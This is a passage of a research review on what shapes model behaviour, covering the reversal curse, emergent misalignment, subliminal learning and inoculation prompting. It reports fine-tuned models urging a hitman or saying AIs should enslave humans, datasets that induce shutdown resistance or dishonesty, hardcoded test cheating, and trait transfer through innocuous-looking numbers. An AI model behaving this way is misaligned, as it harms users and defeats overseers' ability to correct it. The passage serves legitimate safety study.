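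Architecture mattered more when the models were used for a task they had not been trained on, filling in missing parts of a picture. Outputs were still similar among U-Nets and among transformers, but became markedly less similar between the two types. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the partly repaired pictures were unlike anything in training, which would fit the general point that data constrain a network much less on unfamiliar inputs.

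The starting weights also mattered, at least with little data. The researchers pretrained a model on CIFAR-100, a related dataset, then fine-tuned some of its layers on a small part of CIFAR-10. The fine-tuned model agreed less with a model trained from scratch on the same small set, and it reproduced fewer of the training images.

### Why the models invent anything

Diffusion models have a known optimum that no useful image generator reaches. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain what would happen if one did. The ideal direction in which to move a noisy image $\phi$ is

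$$s(\phi)=\frac{1}{1-a}\sum_k w_k(\phi)\,\big(\sqrt{a}\,y_k-\phi\big)$$

Here $y_k$ is the $k$-th training image, $a$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the original image remains under the noise, and $w_k(\phi)$ is the probability that $\phi$ started out as $y_k$. Each training image pulls $\phi$ towards itself with a strength that increases with this probability. As $\phi$ moves closer to one training image, that image becomes more probable and its pull grows, until $\phi$ matches it exactly. A perfect diffusion model could therefore only return its training images.

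So any originality must come from a failure to minimise the loss. Kamb and Ganguli trace this failure to two limits of convolutional networks. One is locality, meaning the change to each pixel depends only on the patch around it. The other is equivariance, meaning the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears.

Suppose the training set has only two images, one all black and one all white. A perfect network always produces one or the other. If the network generates the left and right halves independently, it can also produce two images that are half black and half white, which makes four possibilities. With 16 independent patches there would be $2^{16}$, or 65,536. Real patches overlap and must fit their neighbours, but the number of possible mosaics still grows exponentially. Equivariance also lets a patch from one corner of a training image appear anywhere in a new one. Without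 locality, equivariance would only allow shifted copies of whole images.

Kamb and Ganguli derived a formula for the solution with the lowest squared error under these limits. The formula produces images without training a network, though they had to calibrate the patch size at each stage. They compared its images one by one with those of trained convolutional networks. For the best-matching architecture on each of four image collections, the median $r^2$ was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. According to the theory, some pictures have the wrong number of limbs because distant parts of a picture can't influence each other late in the process.

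Architecture explains why these models invent pictures instead of copying their training images, since we would expect copying from the loss and data alone. It isn't the only cause, because the formula also depends on the training images and the squared error. The different networks that Zhang and colleagues studied may therefore agree partly because they fall short of the optimum in similar ways.

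The theory is less complete for networks with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of an image affect one another. For these networks, the median $r^2$ on CIFAR-10 was about 0.77. All the tests used small images. Commercial image generators are much larger models and also take written instructions. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) builds on the same explanation and examines whether it can lead to a universal theory.

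### Studies that rank the factors

Other researchers compare many trained models to find which factor best predicts how they work internally. A vision network turns each image into a list of numbers called a representation. Two networks have similar representations if images that are close together in one are also close together in the other.

Conwell and colleagues (2024) compared such representations with human brain activity. According to *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026), they found that very different architectures matched the brain about equally well, and that the variety of a model's training images had the most consistent influence. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* found a similar effect of training data in an older, more tightly controlled comparison. All its networks used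 the ResNet-50 architecture and were trained to sort images into categories, but those trained on varied photographs predicted brain responses better than one trained only on faces.

Ciernik and colleagues (2024) reach a different ranking in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. They studied 64 vision models and 23 image collections. For each collection, they measured how similarly each pair of models represented the images, then checked whether the pairs most alike on one collection were also most alike on another. The average correlation was 0.756. It was highest among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and lowest between classifiers and models trained to match images to captions. Architecture had little effect on the correlation.

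These results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Varied training images could make a network more like a brain, while the objective determines how stable its resemblance to other networks is. Ciernik and colleagues also grouped models mainly by training set size and included only models trained on large, varied collections, so their models differed little in the image diversity that mattered in Conwell and colleagues' study. In a separate analysis, training on less diverse images did noticeably affect consistency.

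A more serious problem is that the training objective varied with the data. Only the models trained with captions used the largest datasets, and every model trained on the ImageNet-21k dataset was a classifier. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge this. A difference between the caption models and the classifiers could come from the captions, the number of images or both, and adding more models with the same pairing of objective and data wouldn't separate these explanations.

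Later studies have not settled how these factors rank. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) finds that architecture is the main predictor of similarity. Transformers clustered together whether they were trained with labels, captions or neither, and convolutional networks formed a separate cluster. This conflicts with Ciernik and colleagues, whose models grouped by objective and showed no obvious grouping by architecture. The choice of models is a likely reason for the conflict. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compares 435 pairs drawn from 30 models and finds that similarity rises with the amount of text and images used to train whichever model in the pair had less data.

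| Study | What it measured | Leading factor |
|---|---|---|
| Conwell and colleagues | Match with human brain activity | Variety of training images |
| Ciernik and colleagues | Whether similarity carries over between image collections | Objective |
| *The Triangle of Similarity* | Similarity between networks | Architecture family |
| *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* | Similarity between networks | Amount of training data stands out |

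*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) used a cleaner design, comparing 19 architectures trained on one task and, separately, one architecture trained on nine tasks. Both groups shared a small core of dimensions, meaning directions along which their representations vary. Keeping only the most widely shared dimensions, fewer than ten of them, barely reduced a network's similarity to the brain. That similarity therefore came mostly from something that did not depend on the choice of architecture or task. The networks also differ in many ways outside this core, and these differences could still affect behaviour.

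Tests of how well models match brain activity may be too insensitive to rank anything, so a factor can look unimportant simply because the test can't detect its effect. When Höfling and colleagues tested 47 models, several tied for the best match with most brain regions, although they differed in data, objective and architecture. On one of the two measures, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brain activity did. Under a stricter test, the scores of models that had been tied differed sharply.

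### The reversal curse

Language models offer a sharper test of the loss. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on a fact in one order often can't recall it in the other, a failure known as the reversal curse. A model that has learned "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'" may be unable to say who directed *A Journey through Time*. Strong models can often answer if the sentence is in the prompt, so the problem is in recalling what training stored in the weights.

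To see how the loss could cause this, take a fact with only two tokens, $x_1$ followed by $x_2$. The next-token loss is

$$-\log p(x_1)-\log p(x_2\mid x_1)$$

Training never fits $p(x_1\mid x_2)$, which the reverse question requires. One could calculate it from the other quantities using the rules of probability, but training does not force the network's answer to a reverse prompt to obey those rules.

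*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) compares this with an any-order objective, which hides a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and trains the model to fill them in from the rest. The table shows the percentage of exact answers.

| Training data | Next-token: forward | Next-token: backward | Any-order: forward | Any-order: backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pairs of keys and values | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
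| Biographies of 10,000 invented people | 100 | 0 | 100 | 68 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14 | 4.3 | 11 | 7.9 |

In the main experiments, each objective had a network designed for it, so differences in the results could have come from the networks. But Kitouni and colleagues also ran all the objectives on one architecture and report consistent results. Any-order training also helped with planning. On a task that required finding the right branch of a small graph, it reached 100% accuracy, while next-token training reached 50%, no better than guessing between branches.

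The invented pairs are a very clean case of the objective making a difference while the text stays the same. The advantage on Wikipedia is much smaller and comes with worse forward recall. Those models had only 100 million parameters, and any-order training is a harder task that takes longer to learn, so the experiment doesn't show how large models would compare after equally thorough training.

Whether "the loss" is the right name for what changed is also debatable, since both objectives score a prediction by minus the logarithm of its probability. They differ in which tokens the model must predict and from what context, and developers can change that by editing the text. Kitouni and colleagues got perfect backward recall from next-token training on the invented pairs by adding copies in reverse order, with each name or phrase kept intact. Reversing the text token by token didn't help, because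 it scrambled the phrases the model had to produce.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, kept the next-token loss and put a copy of each fact, with some words hidden, before the complete fact. On facts about fictional celebrities, this raised accuracy on reverse questions from nearly 0 to 45%. When the copies never hid the name that the reverse question would ask for, accuracy fell to 0. The model had to be trained to recover that name from the rest of the sentence. The same was true of a model trained with a loss designed for filling in hidden words.

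The direction of the reversal curse depends on the data as well as the loss. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) notes that the next-token loss does not inherently favour forward text, and that models trained on fully reversed text can learn about as well as those trained on forward text. Models fail in one direction because the loss always trains them to predict what comes next, and the training text always states the fact in the same order.

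Architecture also matters here. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) call the explanation based on the objective alone "incomplete" in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. Filling the blank in "___ is B" teaches a model to recover A when B is on its right. The reverse question, "B is ___", puts B on the left, and the objective doesn't explain why training on the first arrangement should help with the second.

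In a network with a single layer, they show that the support which B gives to the answer A is a product

$$\alpha_{ij}\,Y_{A,B}$$

$Y_{A,B}$ is how strongly the network has learned to associate B with A, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is how much the blank at position $i$ attends to the word at position $j$. Training on one arrangement increases $Y_{A,B}$, and the network can use the same association for the other arrangement as long as the blank still attends to B. This works if the network encodes only the distance between words, because position then affects $\alpha$ but not $Y$. If it instead adds a code for each word's absolute position to that word's representation, the association becomes tied to B's position in training.

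Jeon and colleagues changed only how the network encodes position, and kept the data and the fill-in objective the same. The data were sequences of ten tokens that always showed a pair of letters in the same order.

| Position encoding | Forward accuracy | Reverse accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned code for each absolute position | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| RoPE, which rotates vectors according to distance | 99.3% | 43.1% |
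| ALiBi, which adjusts attention according to distance | 99.7% | 99.8% |

A one-layer next-token model scored 99.8% on forward recall and 0% on reverse recall. So in this small system, the right objective made reverse recall possible, and the architecture determined whether it succeeded one time in nine or nearly every time. The proof covers only the one-layer case, but Jeon and colleagues also found the patterns it predicts in two large language models trained to fill in masked text.

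Coda-Forno and colleagues looked inside larger models and found that a fact and its reverse seem to be stored as separate entries. I think this is compatible with the account of Jeon and colleagues, because recalling B from A and recalling A from B are different skills. Jeon and colleagues show that a network can reuse the second skill when B moves to the other side of the blank, but in both accounts the network must first be trained to recover A from B.

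Results for large models are suggestive but poorly controlled. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) presents LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters trained to fill in masked text. Given a line from a famous Chinese poem, LLaDA produced the next line 48.8% of the time and the previous line 42.4% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 82.7% and 34.3%. A fill-in objective should produce a smaller gap like LLaDA's, but the two models also differ in size, training text and many other ways.

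The objective can also affect how much a model learns from the same text. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) cites studies in which fill-in models made better use of repeated text than next-token models did, and overtook them when data were scarce. But the original LLaDA lagged behind strong next-token models of its time.

### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Comparisons of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning usually change the data as well as the objective, since reinforcement learning uses the model's own responses.

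In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained a model on a card game in which players combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a later test. Reinforcement learning improved results under the new rule, while further supervised fine-tuning made them worse. The two methods used the same tasks but different responses and feedback, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the responses or the feedback caused the difference.

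Other studies from 2025 tried to separate the effects of the data and the loss by comparing how much of its old abilities a model forgets when it learns a new task by different methods. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at the same level of success on the new task. They then tested methods that share features with both. Training on the model's own correct responses, without penalising wrong ones, preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that penalised wrong responses but used a fixed set of examples behaved more like supervised fine-tuning. Chen, Razin and colleagues, in *Retaining by Doing*, also attributed reinforcement learning's advantage mainly to training on the model's own outputs.

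The five-answer example from the discussion of optima shows why this could be. Suppose a textbook always uses the correct answer to which the starting model gave a probability of 0.10. Supervised fine-tuning on the textbook pushes that probability towards 1, where the model's KL divergence from the starting model is $\log(1/0.10)$, about 2.30. The developer could instead collect the model's own answers, discard the wrong half and train on the rest with the same log loss. At the optimum, each correct answer has twice its starting probability, so the divergence is only $\log 2$, about 0.69. Reinforcement learning with a very weak penalty has nearly the same optimum as training on these filtered answers.

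Shenfeld and colleagues found that this divergence, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting well across methods. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, they chose supervised targets that kept the model as close as possible to its starting point, and the model forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that the reinforcement learning objective itself doesn't explain the reduced forgetting, at least in a system that small. The reward still matters when a model trains on its own answers, because it determines which ones are kept.

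## Experiments that keep the loss and change the data: emergent misalignment

The experiments on the reversal curse changed the objective, but others keep it and change the training examples. In the most surprising of these, fine-tuning a model on a few thousand examples about one subject can change its answers on subjects absent from the examples.

### Insecure code and its controls

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an experiment they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for help with code without mentioning security, and the answer is code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. For example, the code in one answer copies a file as requested, but also lets every user of the computer change the copy.

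As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman, and when asked for its thoughts on AI, it said that AIs should enslave humans. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

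Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% figure comes from eight questions the original study picked because they drew interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, still well above zero.

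The controls used the same training method on different examples. Training on secure code written for the same kind of request did not produce similar misalignment, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. In the most informative control, the broad misalignment did not appear when the model trained on the same insecure code but the user explicitly asked for security flaws, for example for educational purposes.

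In this last comparison, the target answers were the same and only the requests before them differed. The requests changed what the answers implied about the assistant, because secretly inserting a flaw into somebody's program is malicious, while supplying one for a lesson is helpful. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the result depends on the intent the model perceives behind the answers. Another possible explanation is that a model asked for insecure code probably assigns it a higher probability from the start, so the gap between prediction and target is smaller and training changes the weights less. The control does not distinguish between these two explanations.

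The effect also appears with examples that contain no code. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on the 14,927 sequences, with the instruction removed. The sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911. This copy gave misaligned answers, most often when the question imitated the format of the training examples. Copies trained on numbers that GPT-4o had produced with no instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, gave almost none.

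*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) makes the cleanest comparison. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Twelve of the datasets had a twin with the same requests but good answers, and both training runs in each pair used the same settings, random seed and next-token loss. They tested the models for eight kinds of bad behaviour, from deception to discrimination, with 3,202 items in all, and left out any item on the subject of the model's own fine-tuning dataset. The models trained on good answers stayed close to zero on these tests. They trained each pair only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

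### What the controls show about the loss

Both models in each pair were trained with the same loss, so the loss can't explain why one recommends a hitman and the other does not. Within each pair, the training examples are the actual difference maker and the loss accounts for 0 bits of the difference in behaviour, although training needed both.

These experiments never varied the loss, so they can't show that changing the data matters more than changing the loss. A test could use the loss $1-p$, which gives little weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. An aligned model may well assign low probability to the insecure lines, in which case it would learn less from the same 6,000 examples.

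The dataset doesn't fully explain the behaviour either. It contains no questions about husbands or world rulers, and a model that wrote insecure code but was otherwise unchanged would fit the examples just as well.

### Narrow and broad solutions

*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) compared these two outcomes. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the comparison showed that models reach the broad solution much more easily than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability.

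An invented model with two adjustable numbers shows how this can happen. Raising $a$ makes a harmful answer more likely on every request, and raising $b$ makes it more likely only on requests for code. The log-odds of a harmful answer are

$$-3+a+b\ \text{ for code},\qquad -3+a\ \text{ for everything else}$$

Both $a$ and $b$ start at zero, so the model initially gives harmful answers to about 5% of requests of every kind. The loss on an insecure-code example has the same slope in $a$ and $b$, so gradient descent raises them equally. Once both reach 3, the model writes insecure code 95% of the time and gives harmful answers to half of all other requests.

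| Solution | $a$ | $b$ | Harmful answers on code | Harmful answers elsewhere | Squared distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 3 | 3 | 95% | 50% | 18 |
| Narrow | 0 | 6 | 95% | 5% | 36 |

The two solutions have identical loss on the training data. Gradient descent finds the broad one because it is nearer. The broad one is nearer because this network happens to use $a$ for every kind of request. In a network that kept code entirely separate, the bad behaviour would not spread to other requests. Adding good answers to ordinary questions would also limit the spread, since they would push $a$ back down. Real models respond similarly to mixed data. Betley and colleagues cite a study by OpenAI researchers in which the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure.

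Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured this kind of sharing in real models before fine-tuning. They recorded the model's internal activations on 822 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, then calculated how far these lay from the average activations on the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The pattern is somewhat less tidy for single prompts than −0.73 suggests, because that figure comes from the best-performing layer and from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts. Still, the result shows that the harm spreads unevenly and that the model's existing representations help determine where it spreads.

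The broad solution also differs between datasets. Soligo and colleagues had earlier found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice changed internally in nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, where the directions had an average similarity of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. Between medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

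Even the format of the examples matters. For instance, Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice about donating blood as a program that returned the same advice. Changing the format while keeping the content lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. They take their results as evidence against the popular view that the model adopts a general evil persona. The results are at least evidence that "bad data" is too coarse a description of the cause.

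### Differences between models and training runs

The same training examples affect some models much more than others. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned two versions of each of twelve open models (4 billion to 671 billion parameters), one on secure code and one on insecure code. They tested the models with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and ran the experiment twice. The insecure-code version was significantly more misaligned than the secure-code version in both runs for only two models, and in one run for three others.

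Both of the consistently affected models had more than 200 billion parameters. Across the twelve models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67. But the models also came from different developers and were trained on different text. Models that started out better aligned also tended to lose more alignment.

The result also depended on the subject of the examples. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all twelve models, including small ones that insecure code had hardly affected. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the overlap between bad medical advice and the test's questions about harm and safety.

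| Fine-tuning data | Models affected | Cases avoidable by stopping early, with at least 90% of the task learned |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 2 of 12 in both runs, 3 more in one run | 5 of 7 |
| Reckless medical advice | 12 of 12 | None |

The last column comes from versions of each model saved during training. With insecure code, models usually learned the task first and became broadly misaligned later. After 8 of 40 steps, one run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. Stopping at the right moment avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task in five of seven cases, and 75% and 87% in the other two. GPT-4o's developer does not give access to versions saved during training, so the researchers reduced the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all the coding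 behaviour.

So the same loss and the same examples can produce an aligned or a misaligned model, depending on how long training continues or how large its steps are. A "safe" version may still be slightly misaligned, because the label means only that the test found no significant difference. Betley and colleagues saw a similar order of events in another model but doubted that stopping early would help, since the model kept improving at the task after misalignment had begun. The two views are compatible if a developer can accept slightly worse task performance, but neither gives much reason to expect early stopping to work for the medical data.

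Zhang and colleagues looked for a training run that would fit the bad examples equally well while doing less harm elsewhere. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice and varied the learning-rate schedule, for example by letting the rate fall smoothly or raising and lowering it in cycles. In most cases misalignment grew as the training loss fell, whichever schedule they used. Some runs seemed to combine a lower loss with better behaviour, but this advantage shrank as the researchers added test questions, which suggests it was mostly noise. Changing the schedule may be too mild an intervention to lead a model to the narrow solution.

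The scoring rule was the same in every run, so the link between training loss and misalignment is no argument for privileging it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict which questions would later draw bad answers. The activations accounted for between 20% and 50% of the variation in later scores. The original model can't be the whole explanation, because the datasets did not all produce bad answers on the same questions. To check that the effect does not depend on machine-written data, they trained one model on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from the Stack Exchange network of websites, and another on the most downvoted. Both became broadly misaligned, the second more so. Some of the damage therefore came from fine-tuning on this material regardless of the answers' quality, so comparing a model only with its original would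 overstate the effect of bad answers.

An unnoticed difference between datasets can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign a misaligned model, which then stayed aligned even after more training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the risky advice could misalign the model again. They reproduced emergent misalignment itself, so the title's "mirage" refers mainly to the recovery. The study used one model and mostly one dataset, but answer length is easy to overlook in any comparison of good and bad examples.

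### Subliminal learning

A reader can see that the training examples in emergent misalignment are bad, but Cloud and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) found that traits can also pass between models through data with no visible connection to those traits. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out any reference to the animal, they fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, and the student acquired the same preference. The transfer worked when teacher and student came from the same base model and generally failed otherwise.

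Their theoretical explanation relies on the shared starting point. Let both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's new liking correspond to a small change $\varepsilon\Delta$ in its weights. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the slope of each output with respect to each weight. If the student learns to imitate these outputs using squared error, its first step is $\eta\,\varepsilon J^{\top}J\Delta$, with $\eta$ the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

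$$\Delta\cdot\left(\eta\,\varepsilon\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta\right)=\eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\;\ge\;0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so imitation never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the student has different weights, its $J$ is different and the two factors no longer combine into a square, so the guarantee is lost. The argument covers one small step and doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer, but it shows why training on unrelated text can transfer one.

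*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a finding that the signal depends mostly on a few "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Leaving these out of training removes most of the transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student need the same initial weights because they must share the internal structures that connect a preference to a pattern of numbers.

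More recent experiments show that this requirement is too strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small open models in which they could vary the random starting weights and the order of the pretraining data separately. They counted a run as a transfer if the student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every comparison student trained on neutral numbers did. The table gives the results for models with 160 million parameters.

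| What teacher and student shared | Runs with transfer | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same pretrained model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Random starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer occurred in every condition, even between models with different architectures, but it was far stronger when the teacher and student were the same model. Starting both models from the same random weights increased transfer considerably, though most of that gain disappeared when they were pretrained differently. In these small models, the strongest transfers between different models often required long training that damaged the student's general language ability, so such transfers may be weaker in practice.

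Tang and colleagues also tested how much of the signal was in the numbers themselves. They replaced each number with a random one, weighted by how often the biased teacher began a sequence with it. This removed any connection between the numbers in a sequence but preserved between 40% and 92% of the transfer in one family of models. In another family it preserved only 5% to 36%, and earlier studies of larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers nearly eliminated the effect. The effect of a dataset therefore depends partly on the model trained on it.

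In a further experiment, students wrote their own text and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave every possible next token. Preferences then passed between different models about as readily as between a teacher and student built on the same model. The experiment changed both the objective and the data, so it can't show which change made sharing a model less important.

In subliminal learning, two students can train on the same numbers with the same loss, yet one acquires a strong preference for an animal while the other hardly changes, because their weights differed before fine-tuning. In the insecure-code controls, by contrast, two copies of one model diverged because their examples differed.

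### Predicting the side effects of a dataset

Developers would like to know how a dataset will affect a model before they train on it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which training examples about business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, which was discovered only after the model's release.

To study many such cases, they built an automated search for small datasets that look ordinary but change how a model behaves elsewhere. The search found 6,575 datasets that produced at least one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending drunk driving. One of these datasets consists of everyday questions with nothing distressing in them, yet the model trained on it answers criticism with repeated apologies.

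Machine learning researchers did little better than chance at predicting the effects. Ye and colleagues gave 21 of them a selection from 64 of the datasets and asked which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Guessing scores this high because most datasets cause several of the behaviours, and any of these counted as correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time.

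On a stricter count, which accepts only the behaviour the search targeted, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, while random guessing would score 12.5%. Much of the model's advantage on the looser count came from how often it answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. The search also favoured datasets whose effects are hard to guess, so people may be better at predicting the effects of ordinary training data.

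The search had used a single small model, but 72% of the datasets had the same side effect in all five of the other models that Ye and colleagues tried. They conclude that the side effects are largely properties of the data, which is fair for most of the collection. But among the datasets whose effects the AI judges failed to predict, only 53% had the same effect in all five models, so the less obvious effects depended more on which model was trained.

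Current models are bad at forecasting whether a given model will go wrong, which is a different task from choosing among effects. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a particular fault, such as flattery or deception. On a test set with equal numbers of yes and no answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance.

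A method that broke the problem into parts reached 69.7%. An AI auditor read the dataset and rated how consistently it encouraged the fault and how broadly it encouraged bad behaviour. A simple formula then combined these ratings with how often the fault appeared after fine-tuning in other cases and how often the target model already showed it. Differences between datasets mattered more than differences between models or faults. That ranking depends on the range of cases, as in Lewontin's argument about genes and environments, and these datasets varied from harmless geography questions to deliberately corrupted advice.

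*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model more directly to predict the effect of fine-tuning, without any training. The researchers average the model's activations over the training examples, add this average to its activations on a test question and see how the answer changes. For one dataset of innocent-looking text, the method predicted that the rate at which the model named the panda as its favourite animal would rise from 13.4% to 25.8%, and fine-tuning raised it to 30.0%. Searching the text for keywords, or asking GPT-4o to judge it, revealed nothing. But the method also predicted that a liking for New York City would rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, and fine-tuning reduced it to 3.4%. The researchers also chose the strength of the added activations that gave the best result, which a developer could not do before knowing the outcome.

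## Experiments and incidents in which only the prompt changes

A prompt can affect behaviour during training or when someone uses the finished model. In training, it precedes the target answer and changes what the model learns from that answer. In use, it changes the model's answer but not its weights. The insecure-code control in which users asked for the flaws is an example of the first, because only the requests in the training data changed and the code stayed the same. A training prompt is technically part of the data, but developers can change it without changing the answers or the loss.

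### Inoculation prompting

Two papers from 2025 describe a method called inoculation prompting. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, leaves the training answers unchanged, and omits the request after training. The resulting model shows less of that behaviour than one trained without the request.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then did both on unrelated prompts. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish without them.

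The researchers also put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples in three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One of these datasets contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The broad misalignment nearly disappeared, but the models still learned the narrow task, such as writing insecure code.

The instruction has to describe the behaviour. Telling the model that its code often has a subtle error worked, but a nearly identical instruction that left out the error did not. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a small model on programs that cheat by hardcoding the answer to a test. When the instructions during training asked for this cheating, the resulting model cheated less and wrote more correct programs. Unrelated instructions did much worse. In four of five cases, instructions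 that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training also suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The exception was a base model that did not follow the instructions at all. Small changes in wording can also matter. Changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made one instruction far less effective at preventing flattery.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the answer less surprising, so training has less to change. In Ren's formula, the gap between prediction and target is smaller. For example, log loss pushes a Spanish word's score up by 0.99 units if the model gives the word a probability of 1%, but by only 0.10 if the instruction has already raised that probability to 90%.

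*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) describes another process, in which the model learns to show a habit only when an instruction repeated in every training example is present. Even an arbitrary instruction can keep a habit from spreading in this way.

An invented model shows how the two processes combine. In it, $a$ raises the log-odds of the unwanted behaviour on every prompt, and $c$ raises them only when the training instruction is present. The log-odds are $-3+a$ without the instruction and $s+a+c$ with it, where $s$ is $-3$ for an arbitrary instruction and $2$ for one that asks for the behaviour. Both $a$ and $c$ start at zero, and training raises them equally until the behaviour appears 95% of the time with the instruction (log-odds of about 3).

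| Instruction during training | $a$ | $c$ | Behaviour afterwards, without the instruction | Behaviour afterwards, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | – | 95% | – |
| Arbitrary | 3 | 3 | 50% | 95% |
| Asks for the behaviour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 95% |

The arbitrary instruction helps because $c$ supplies half of the change that training requires. The relevant one helps much more because little change is required. Comparisons on real models show a similar order. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation lowered emergent misalignment in three models from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3%, and relevant instructions beat placebo ones. The drawback, shown in the last column, is that anyone who supplies the instruction still gets the behaviour.

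### The same reward with a different prompt

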